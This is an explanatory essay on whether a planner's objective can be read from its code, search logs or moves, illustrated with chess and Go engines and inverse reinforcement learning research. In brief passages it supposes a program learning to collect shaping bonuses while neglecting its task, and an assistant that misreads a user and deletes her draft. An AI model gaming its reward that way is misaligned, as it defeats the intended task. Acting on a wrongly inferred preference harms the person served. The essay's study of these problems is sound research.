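# Reading a planner's objective from its search: evidence from chess and Go engine failures

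## The question and the parts of a game engine

Deep Blue was a chess computer that a team at IBM built in the 1990s. It lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996, but a revised version won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5 on 11 May 1997. Nobody on the team could play anywhere near that well. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a 1996 interview by John Horgan for Scientific American, Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, said that any cheap commercial program could thrash him.

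A game engine looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move with the best prospects. The builders of the chess engine Deep Blue wrote those steps themselves, so they knew how it chose its moves even though they could not foresee which ones it would choose. Writers on AI safety have used it as a model case for that reason. If people can learn a planner's objective (whatever its choices are organised to bring about) by reading how it works, they have some basis for trusting or distrusting it even when they can't predict its individual actions. It is an open question how much of the objective a reader can recover this way. Chess and Go engines are a good place to test it because people have traced some of their failures to particular parts.

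### Unforeseen moves, expected wins

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky make the claim about Deep Blue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a general essay on machine ethics. They first describe a toaster, whose designer pictures bread next to a heating element. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, and the toaster may set fire to a cloth if someone puts one in. Deep Blue's programmers could not picture every case in advance, because chess has far too many positions to list a reply to each, and a list of moves they thought good would have produced a player no stronger than themselves. So they wrote a procedure that computes the link between a move and its distant consequences, which meant giving up the ability to predict the moves. They were still justifiably confident that the moves would tend to steer the game toward positions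 that the rules define as winning.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude from this that, because nobody can check a more general system's behaviour situation by situation, "we must verify what the system is trying to do". They admit that this puts an engineer in an awkward position, like someone who swears that his aeroplane is safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. Engineers need a method for telling such an assurance from wishful thinking.

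A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concede that nobody could learn by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They write that the most one could guarantee is what an agent is trying to do, "given its knowledge". The two matches fit this well, since the 1996 machine lost even though it was playing to win as much as its successor was. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, attributes the defeat partly to gaps in the machine's chess knowledge. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), he recounts that the score was level after four games, and that Kasparov then pinpointed the weaknesses and won the last two easily.

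Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the usual argument for why the moves should be unpredictable even to people who have the program in front of them. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would play could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. A reader of the entry objected that one could work through the program with pencil and paper and get every move right. That is true, and Claude Shannon, the mathematician whose design later chess programs followed, made the same point in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He observed that the designer can calculate the machine's move in any position and so "in a sense" play an equally good game, but that the calculation would take far too long. By Hsu's figures, the 1997 machine searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, and an ordinary computer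 would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position. At one instruction a second, a single move could take some 50 million years.

An observer who cannot predict a player's moves may still be able to predict the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who, as a player gets stronger, becomes less sure of the next move and more sure of the final result. (The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind greater than his own.) In the entry's thought experiment, the observer writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer expects the same from both players on any single move, but expects to lose a whole game to Deep Blue and win one against RandomBlue.

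A small example resolves the apparent contradiction. Suppose a player must choose ten times in a game between a winning move and a losing move that look alike to the observer. The observer gives each move a 50 per cent chance of being played. RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the winning move all ten times, while a player that can work out the consequences always does. The observer's forecasts of individual moves may be perfectly calibrated for both players, but they omit that Deep Blue's choices depend on which move wins and RandomBlue's do not. An observer with unlimited computing power would also see which move wins, so the apparent contradiction would not arise.

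When Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably better than it looks, because Deep Blue plays only the move it rates above every alternative. The same move from RandomBlue is probably bad, because RandomBlue picks at random according to the observer's guesses about Deep Blue. Yudkowsky had tried an earlier version of the experiment in *Expected Creative Surprises*, with Kasparov in Deep Blue's place. One reader there noticed that the random copy plays better when the guesser is better, so a copy that used Kasparov's guesses about his own moves would be a formidable player. RandomBlue's weakness therefore reflects how little the observer knows about chess.

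Near the end of the first game of the 1997 rematch, in a lost position, Deep Blue was calculating a move that would have prolonged the game against Kasparov, but at the last second it switched to a much worse one. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, told the story in Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio report. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. According to Campbell, there was none, because a bug had made the program play at random. His theory is that the move led Kasparov to overrate the machine and so to resign the second game in a position he could have drawn. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, passed on a flat denial that the move had any effect on him. Whether or not it did, a surprising move is evidence of a deep plan only if it came out of the search.

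Predicting a planner's result requires knowing more than its objective. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure they will reach the airport. This prediction assumes that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan, and knows the streets. Only the first assumption is about the friend's objective. If the car ends up at the harbour, any of the three could be the false one.

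A reader of the essay remarked that a pinball also ends up in the hole by a path nobody can calculate, and that this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another replied that the odds at each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but that to work out the result of Kasparov's game from the odds on each of his moves, one must also know that he is trying to win.

### How an engine picks a move

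In Shannon's design, the program gives each finished game a terminal score of 1 if the engine won, 0 if it drew, and -1 if it lost. From the current position, the program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on. These branching sequences of moves form the search tree. One move by one player is called a ply.

In an example position, the engine has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has two replies to each. Move A gives up a pawn for an attack that wins many moves later. Move B leads to a draw whatever the opponent does. Move C sets a trap that wins if the opponent falls into it and loses otherwise.

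| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Terminal score, with best play to the end | Estimate after two plies, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 1 | -1 |
| A | a2 | 1 | +5 |
| B | b1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | b2 | 0 | +1 |
| C | c1 | -1 | -4 |
| C | c2 | 1 | +9 |

To compare its moves, the engine needs a backup rule, which turns the numbers at the ends of the tree into one number for each move. The classic rule is minimax. A position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest value among the replies, since a good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. A position where the engine is to move gets the highest value among its moves. With the terminal scores, A is worth 1, B 0 and C -1, so the engine plays A and wins.

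No computer can do this for a whole game of chess. Shannon reckoned about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so roughly a thousand continuations for each pair of moves, and about 10¹²⁰ for a game of 40 moves. A machine that handled one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. The search has to stop somewhere, and the depth at which it stops is the search horizon. Beyond it the engine relies on an evaluation function, an estimate of how good an unfinished position is. Shannon's example, seen from White's side, is a weighted sum of differences:

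f = Σ wᵢ(nᵢ − nᵢ′)

Here nᵢ is White's count of some feature, nᵢ′ is Black's count, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. A pawn has a weight of 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5, a queen 9 and a king 200. Each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) subtracts half a point from its side's score, and each legal move available to a side adds a tenth of a point. Shannon left the list open for further terms. To account for checkmate, he weighted the king above everything else combined, so that no gain in material could make up for losing it.

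The last column of the table shows the same tree with the horizon at two plies and estimates in pawns. Minimax now gives A -1, B 0 and C -4. The engine plays B and draws a game that it could have won, because the search is deep enough to find the missing pawn after A but not the win. Engine programmers call this family of failures the horizon effect. Shannon warned from the start that the formula makes no sense in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single ply. Programs now continue the search through captures until the position settles, an extra stage called quiescence search.

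The backup rule matters as much as the estimates. If the engine kept the same estimates but took the average of the replies instead of the lowest, A would come to +2, B to +0.5 and C to +2.5. The engine would play C, the trap, because averaging amounts to assuming that the opponent blunders half the time, and it would lose to anyone who saw the trap.

The last part is the selection rule, which picks a move once each has a value, usually the one with the highest. Shannon suggested choosing at random between moves of nearly equal value, because otherwise an opponent who had won once could win again by repeating the same game.

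### Search with learned networks

The strongest Go programs grow the tree differently, using Monte Carlo tree search. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, this search works in many small steps. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have done well so far and those seldom tried. A policy network, the part of a neural network that proposes likely good moves, biases this choice towards its proposals. When the path reaches a position not yet in the tree, a value network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program adds that estimate to a running average for every move along the path. After hundreds or thousands of steps, it usually plays the move with the most visits.

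Averaging does less harm here than in the table because the visits are uneven. The search also looks for the opponent's good replies, so most of the visits below C would go to c1. If nine in ten did, C's average would drop from +2.5 to -2.7. A would average -0.4 and B +0.1, so the engine would play B, as minimax did. After only a little search, the average can still be misleading.

AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and training adjusted its value network to predict how they ended. DeepMind's programmers wrote no formula for king safety or weak pawns. The search uses the terminal score whenever it reaches a finished game, and the value network also learned from that score. Other engines mix the designs. Stockfish, a leading chess program, uses the older kind of search but evaluates positions with a small neural network.

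### Three senses of the objective

When people talk about what an engine is optimizing, they may mean its designers' purpose, the terminal score in the program, or the number the search maximizes at its horizon.

The designers' purpose need not be anywhere in the code. IBM's team wanted to beat the world champion in a match at regulation speed, and C. J. Tan, its manager, described the project to Horgan as part of a wider effort to learn how to use parallel computers. Deep Blue contained neither goal. The program did not even make every decision about the game. When Kasparov offered a draw early in the fifth game of the 1996 match, the team turned it down, and Kasparov went on to win. Campbell explained that the program itself never accepted draws and that the humans made that decision.

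The terminal score is in the code, but it has little or no effect for most of a chess game because the search reaches few finished games or none. The engine instead compares the outputs of its evaluation function, which depend on weights that people set and adjust. Deep Blue's evaluation covered pawn structure, trapped pieces, the shelter around the king and much else, and the team changed some of the weights between games of the 1997 match. Each change altered what the search was maximizing, though the value of a win stayed the same. Shannon had foreseen that changing such weights would change a machine's style of play.

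"Chess computers optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize," Hsu wrote, adding that this sometimes produces strange behaviour never seen in human play. His claim is accurate for the score an engine assigns to positions where its search stops, but it holds for the designers' purpose only to the extent that they managed to write that purpose down.

An engine can therefore go wrong in two ways. It has a wrong aim if it pursues something other than the intended result. It has a wrong belief if it pursues the intended result but misjudges which moves lead there. These terms identify where in the program the fault lies and don't imply that the engine has a mind.

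The table shows how alike the two can look. Suppose a programmer mixes up the terminal scores and enters 1 for a draw and 0 for a win. A search to the end of the game now values A at 0, B at 1 and C at -1, so the engine plays B and gives up a won game, even though its search made no errors. The engine that stopped after two plies also played B. Its terminal scores were correct, but it mistook the winning attack for the loss of a pawn. A search deep enough to reach the win would make that engine play A, but the engine with the mixed-up scores would still play B however deep it searched.

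Errors in the evaluation function are harder to classify. An engine that overvalues pawns could be called greedy, with pawns as part of its objective, or mistaken about how much pawns help it win. Shannon remarked that a machine of this type will readily sacrifice its queen to give checkmate, provided the whole combination fits within its computing limits. This supports the second reading, because a program whose aim was to keep queens would not make the sacrifice. The evaluation function therefore acts as a belief about winning wherever the terminal score can override it. Beyond the search horizon nothing overrides it, so a greedy engine and a mistaken one make the same moves there.

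Some failures come from neither the program's aim nor its beliefs. In the first game of the 1997 match, the program played a random move instead of the one its search had found.

### Reading the rule and reading the log

One can inspect an engine by reading its rule or its log, and Deep Blue's builders could inspect the rule much more easily. Hsu explains the rule in a few paragraphs. The search takes the maximum value on the engine's turn and the minimum on the opponent's, and it uses the evaluation function where it stops. Someone who has checked the signs knows that the search ranks wins above losses, without having looked at any games.

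Deep Blue kept little record of what its search did in a given position. In 1996 an IBM spokeswoman suggested that the team explain some of the machine's moves from its first game against Kasparov. Campbell said that this was hard because each move came from a search of some 20 billion positions. "And we can only see... one line of moves," Hsu added. Tan explained that recording so many positions was difficult, so the machine printed only its principal line, the sequence in which both sides play what the search considers best. This line might run to a dozen plies, or more where the moves were forcing. The reasons for rejecting every other move were in the billions of positions that nobody saw. Running the search again might not recover them, because Deep Blue divided its work among many processors, and Hsu said that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently in the same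 position.

A wrong aim should show up in the rule, as the mixed-up terminal scores would, but wrong beliefs concern particular positions, and people need the log, or at least the games, to find them. IBM released Deep Blue's detailed logs only after it had retired the machine. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, analysis of the logs showed that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes. Nobody could have found those mistakes by reading about maxima and minima. A correct description of the rule also doesn't guarantee that the program follows it. Deep Blue would still have played its random move in the first game even if the team had described the selection rule correctly that day.

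Learned networks make a program's evaluation harder to read, although the search loop of a program like AlphaZero is as readable as Deep Blue's. Hsu's team could find the weight for a given feature and adjust it overnight, but a value network's estimate depends on millions of unlabelled weights. Someone who reads the code can learn that the network was trained to predict results, but not how well it predicts them in unusual positions. People have had to find that out by playing against such programs, and some of them have beaten very strong Go programs.

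## Why moves alone do not settle the objective, and how mistakes help

An observer who cannot read a program's code can still watch it play and try to work out what objective would explain its moves. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the policy or a sample of its actions.

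Inferring a player's objective from its moves requires an assumption about how well the player pursues that objective. Most methods assume that the player is optimal, or that it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(value), so that it usually chooses well and errs at random. The second assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, describes game engines poorly, because an engine that cannot search past a certain depth tends to make the same error whenever it reaches the same position. An observer who expects only random errors will eventually conclude that the engine prefers the bad move.

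### One move, opposite aims

Suppose a position has three moves, a, b and c. For a player that wants to win, a one-ply search values them at +1, 0 and -1, but a three-ply search values them at -4, 0 and +4. Move a might take a pawn and then lose a rook. A player that wants to win and looks one ply ahead will usually play a, because it sees only the pawn. A player that wants to lose and looks three plies ahead will also play a, to get rid of the rook.

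Bayes' rule can quantify the observer's difficulty. Suppose the player wants either to win or to lose and searches either one ply or three, and the observer considers the four combinations equally likely. Each player picks a move with probability proportional to exp(value), with the sign of the values reversed for players that want to lose. The one-ply player that wants to win picks move a with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹), or about 0.67.

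| Aim | Search depth | Probability of playing a | Observer's probability after seeing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 ply | 0.665 | 0.383 |
| Win | 3 plies | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Lose | 1 ply | 0.090 | 0.052 |
| Lose | 3 plies | 0.982 | 0.565 |

The same move can be good evidence for either aim, depending on what the observer knows about the search. After a single move, the probability that the player wants to win drops from 0.5 to about 0.38. If the observer then learns that the search is one ply deep, only the two one-ply rows remain, and the probability rises to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090), or about 0.88. Learning instead that the depth is three plies would lower it to about 0.0003.

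Suppose the player then reaches another position, where moves a, b and c are worth +1, 0 and -1 at one ply and +4, 0 and -4 at three, so a is the best move at both depths. The player chooses a again. The probability that it wants to win rises to 0.98, and the probability that it searches only one ply rises to more than 0.99. Its earlier move now looks like a blunder, and is evidence of a one-ply search because a three-ply player that wanted to win would almost never have made it.

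The calculation works only because its short list of candidates leaves out players that choose the move they rate worst for their own aim. A player that wants to lose, but reliably picks the move that seems least likely to make it lose, plays exactly like one that wants to win. If the list included such players, every candidate would have a counterpart with the opposite aim that makes each move with the same probability. If the observer considers each counterpart as likely as the original, the probability that the player wants to win stays at exactly 0.5, however many moves the observer sees and whatever they learn about the search depth. Programmers have built engines that reverse the choice of move, so such players are not purely imaginary.

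### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They describe a player as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is the planner, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the player's errors and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π. The theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the player would do in every situation, so watching more games cannot help.

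Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear once the observer has watched an optimal player in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises because the observer doesn't know the player's flaws, and watching the player in more environments may not remove it.

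When many explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They construct three absurd pairs of planner and reward that are nearly as simple as any pair can be. The first combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π would take and 0 for any other. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and each action that π would take has a reward of -1. Under the greedy pair, Deep Blue was rewarded only for making exactly the moves that Deep Blue makes, and not for winning.

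A short program can build each of these pairs from π. No pair that fits can be much shorter than π, because applying the pair's planner to its reward produces π. The absurd pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The paper's appendix argues that counting running time as well as length makes little difference.

Another construction, which matters more for game engines, reverses the planner. For any planner p, the reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). If the pair (p, R) fits the policy, then so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. A perfect maximizer of R and a perfect minimizer of −R therefore make the same move in every position, and describing one takes only a few more symbols than describing the other. In chess, a brilliant player whose goal is to win makes the same moves as a player whose goal is to lose and who always chooses the worst move for that goal.

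Acting on a wrong guess about a player's reward could serve the player badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from work on corrupted rewards to a helper who wants to act on the player's behalf but cannot narrow down its reward. For any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

One can object that the shortest program for producing a policy may contain the true planner and the true reward. This is likely for a hand-written chess engine. Any short program that reproduced Deep Blue's moves would probably have to search and score positions much as Deep Blue did. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that same search to output π, so the true pair would be about as short as they are. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much longer, and their reasons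 concern people. A full account of human irrationality would have to record, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An engine has no such quirks unless its programmers put them in.

The objection weakens the case for the absurd pairs but not for the reversed pair. Whether maximizing R is simpler than minimizing −R depends on the language used to describe them. Many planning programs minimize a cost function, and in their terms the reward maximizer needs the extra symbols. Armstrong pointed out in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that physicists can accept rival theories that make identical predictions, because either theory works for prediction. But someone who wants to help a player achieve its objective has to choose between R and −R, because the two call for opposite actions.

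### Bonuses that leave the best play unchanged

Even if the observer knows that the player is perfect, its moves may fit several rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward are certain to leave the best policy as it was. They were interested in reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses for progress so that a program learns faster. The danger is that the program will learn to collect the bonuses and neglect the task. They proved that a bonus is safe if it has this form:

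F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before an action, and s′ is the situation after it. The potential, Φ, is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The discount factor, γ, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

In chess with no discounting (γ = 1), let Φ be the player's lead in material, set to zero once the game is over. Taking a pawn then adds 1 to the reward, losing one subtracts 1, and the last move of the game subtracts whatever lead remains. Over a whole game, the Φ(s′) in each step's bonus cancels the −Φ(s) in the next, so the total bonus depends only on the potential of the starting position, which no move can change. A player rewarded for material as well as winning therefore has the same best policy as one rewarded for winning alone, and an observer of perfect play cannot tell them apart.

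Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, but Ng and colleagues proved that no other change is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the environment. For example, a player that earns and keeps a bonus for every check might delay checkmate to give more checks.

Weak play exposes the material bonus but doesn't show whether it is an aim or a belief. Suppose a player with the bonus searches a few plies and has no evaluation function, so it just adds up the rewards along each line. In a line that doesn't finish the game, the bonuses add up to the material lead at the horizon minus the current lead, so the player chooses the line that leaves it with the most material. An engine with no bonus, whose evaluation function counts material, makes the same moves at every search depth, because both programs score a finished game only by its result. The first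 program has material in its reward and the second has it in its estimates, but no game either one plays could reveal which program is which.

Wiewiora (2011) proved a similar equivalence for programs that learn by estimating how much reward will follow each action and correcting those estimates with experience. A program that receives the potential-based bonus makes the same corrections throughout its training as one that receives no bonus but starts with estimates taken from the potential. An observer who sees only a program's behavior therefore cannot tell whether it received the bonus or started with those estimates.

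A bonus that the player keeps at the end of the game is easier to detect, because the player may refuse a queen sacrifice even when its search has reached the checkmate that follows.

### A known aim with unknown beliefs

The trouble can remain even when the observer knows the aim for certain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies that case. The agent picks whatever action it expects to give the most utility, and the observer sees both its choices and the utility that results. The agent also correctly predicts what each of its actions will do in the environment where the observer has watched it. But the observer doesn't know the agent's world model, its account of why things happen, and has to predict what the agent will do when something changes.

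Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical program that chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can observe, and a patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery. The program then has to treat new patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two world models can make the same predictions about everything the observer has seen but different predictions about these new patients.

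| | Good outcomes, treatment 0 | Good outcomes, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patients on the other drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patients on the other drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A program with the first model will give the new patients treatment 1, while a program with the second will give them treatment 0. Across all the models that fit the data, the program could rate treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 below treatment 0 to 0.8 above it. Without data, the gap could be anywhere from -1 to 1, so the observer has learned something, but not enough to rule out either choice.

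In other cases, the observer can use the data to exclude some choices. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the old environment, and when the observer has watched the agent in several environments. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can exclude nothing.

The problem gets worse when the observer is unsure of the program's aim. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical program that pursues its own version of health, which the observer cannot measure. Suppose that when the measured outcome is good, the program's version agrees with it at least 90 per cent of the time. The program's rating of treatment 1 could then be anywhere from 0.64 below its rating of treatment 0 to 0.82 above it. If the observer assumes no connection between the program's version of health and the measured outcome, the bounds widen to -1 and 1.

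### Reading an aim from flawed play

People infer each other's aims every day and usually agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. For this reason, Armstrong describes inferring aims as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" in *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice*. Several groups have tried to write such assumptions down as a model of the planner, and their methods get information from the planner's mistakes.

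*Human irrationality* (2021) uses a grid world to show why a mistake can reveal more than a correct move. A walker stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its path doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which is up in one version and down in the other. An observer who knows the walker is optimistic can infer its preference from the direction it takes.

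*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies the idea to temptation and false belief. Its agents walk around a small town looking for lunch and choose actions by the same exp(value) rule as in the three-move example. Some discount the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, which makes nearby treats hard to resist. One agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. This is a poor plan whatever the agent prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where it started. The mistake suggests that the agent valued the cafe more but gave in to temptation. An agent that foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

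Their program computes which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting strength and noise best explain the path. In one test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, and the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and could only account for the cafe visit as noise.

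Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them chose the cafe. With a margin of 7 points either way, that is barely distinguishable from an even split. Another of their experiments supports the method better. They asked 71 people to explain a single walk without telling them what the agent knew, and the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program ranked highest. One explanation for a detour that ended at the cafe was that the agent had been heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Both experiments compare the program with human judgement because there was no other standard for imaginary agents. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

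A limit on planning is the flaw closest to a chess engine's. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent that can explore only a random number of states each time it plans. When it reaches that limit, the agent follows its unfinished plan towards the most promising state it has found, then plans again from there. The observer's program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. Whenever the agent moves, the program extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move, and drops those that repeatedly fail to predict the agent's moves.

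In one puzzle used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent has to pass locked doors to reach one of several coloured gems. Its goal is the blue gem, which requires two more keys from the bottom of the map. Instead, it uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and is then stuck for good. An observer who assumed good planning would have trouble explaining this, because the agent's moves are not part of any plan that works. The inference program's estimate shifts towards the blue gem when the agent walks past the door to the red one, and again when it wastes the key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method made more accurate inferences than a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, often with a small fraction of the computation. It needs less computation because it never has to work out the perfect plan for every possible goal.

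All of these observers started with the right kind of flaw in their models, but a wrong guess about the flaw can be worse than none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An assistant that attributed this behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

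Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner's flaw from data. They trained a neural network to stand in for the planner. It took a map and a reward as input and produced a policy. They tested it on artificial agents moving around a grid. Some discounted hyperbolically, some were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping, and one was myopic and went to the nearest reward, ignoring larger ones further away.

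Learning the planner and the reward together does not rule out the reversed pair, even if the agent plans the same way on every map. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. In one version, they gave the network the true reward on some of the maps. The network learned the agent's planning habits there, then kept them fixed while inferring the rewards on the other maps. In the other version, they assumed that the agent was fairly close to optimal. Both versions did somewhat better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned inaccurately, which hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better.

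Their first version has a simple counterpart in chess. An observer can measure how far ahead a player sees by testing it on positions where only its search depth is in doubt, not its goal, and then use that depth to interpret its other moves. Learning the depth raised the probability of "wants to win" from 0.38 to 0.88 in this way.

Inferring a player's objective is harder if the player is improving while the observer watches. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study two such cases. In one, the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner settles into Boltzmann-rational choice. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

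### What access to the code adds

Someone who sees only a planner's moves cannot determine its objective from them, because different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same policy. Someone with the code can look at the planner directly. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong uses a poker game between Alice and Bob to examine how far that helps. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his manner that he has the tens. Armstrong concludes that her action limits the combination of her beliefs and preferences, but neither one alone.

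In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, he writes Alice out as a short program. It computes a chance of winning,

P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

where h₁ comes from the cards, h₂ comes from Bob's behaviour, and a sets how much weight each gets. The program calls if P > 0.5 and folds otherwise. Changing the > to a < turns it into a program that calls when it expects to lose. In this hand, the program with > that looks only at the cards and the program with < that looks only at Bob both call. A reader of the code can point to the symbol that separates them. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this reader, because it concerns what one can learn from the policy alone.

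The reading still depends on what the variables stand for. The name h₂ suggests nothing, and even a label such as "chance of winning" would prove nothing, since a programmer can call a variable anything. Suppose h₂ is low when Bob looks confident. If Alice takes his confidence at face value, a program that folds when h₂ is low is avoiding a loss. If she thinks Bob is bluffing, the same program is folding a hand she expects to win. The reading also assumes that the part of the program that looks like Alice's preference really is hers. A reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice* pointed out that someone who imagines another person has a small model of that person's wishes in their head, and those wishes are not their own.

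Armstrong replies that a variable's connections can determine what it means, if there are enough of them. We could reasonably read h₂ as an estimate of Alice's chances if it rose whenever her cards were better, or if it moved in the right direction each time Bob showed his hand. He also considers a word game in which Alice must guess which word Bob is hinting at, using a map of how Bob associates words. The map is wrong, and it gets worse with every correction. On its own, it would fit a player who was losing on purpose. But if the map is part of a larger model that Alice uses whenever she deals with Bob, and the rest of that model works, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to win and misunderstands him.

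A chess engine has many connections of this kind. Its terminal score depends on the rules of chess, so a reader can set up a checkmate and see what score it gets, without relying on variable names. The minimax code has one part that looks for the lowest value and another that looks for the highest, much as Alice's head may contain Bob's wishes as well as her own. But the reader can check which part chooses the moves the program plays.

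The reversed pair is still possible as a different notation. A programmer could score a win as -1 and have the engine pick the lowest number, and the engine would play as before. Both versions steer towards checkmating the opponent, and do so more reliably with deeper search. Someone who insisted that the second version's objective was to lose, and "repaired" it by reversing its choice of move, would turn a strong player into a terrible one. The code does not rule out that reading. Rejecting it requires assuming that an engine's objective is the result it reaches more often as its search improves. If a program's search and scores are written out, anyone can test what that result is.

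## The score given to finished games

The terminal score is the nearest thing in a game engine to a written objective, and the programmer has some freedom in choosing it. A Go program might score every win alike, or score a large win above a small one. The two versions would mostly make the same moves in a close game, because a move that saves the game is good under either score. They differ when the program has to choose among moves that all win. In such positions, engines have given away points and pieces for nothing, though they usually still won. The exact form of the terminal score explains much of this behavior.

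### Winning by half a point

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets extra points for moving second, normally including a half point to prevent draws. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015, then Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in 2017.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) set AlphaGo's reward at zero for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. A chess engine's search seldom reaches a finished game, but AlphaGo's search quickly played out a game to the end from each new position it evaluated. It recorded who won and mixed that result with the value network's estimate. Neither number depended on the margin of victory.

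Suppose AlphaGo must choose between a safe move and a greedy one, and any loss would be by 10 points.

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin of a win | Expected terminal score | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 1 point | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Greedy | 97% | 30 points | 0.94 | 28.8 |

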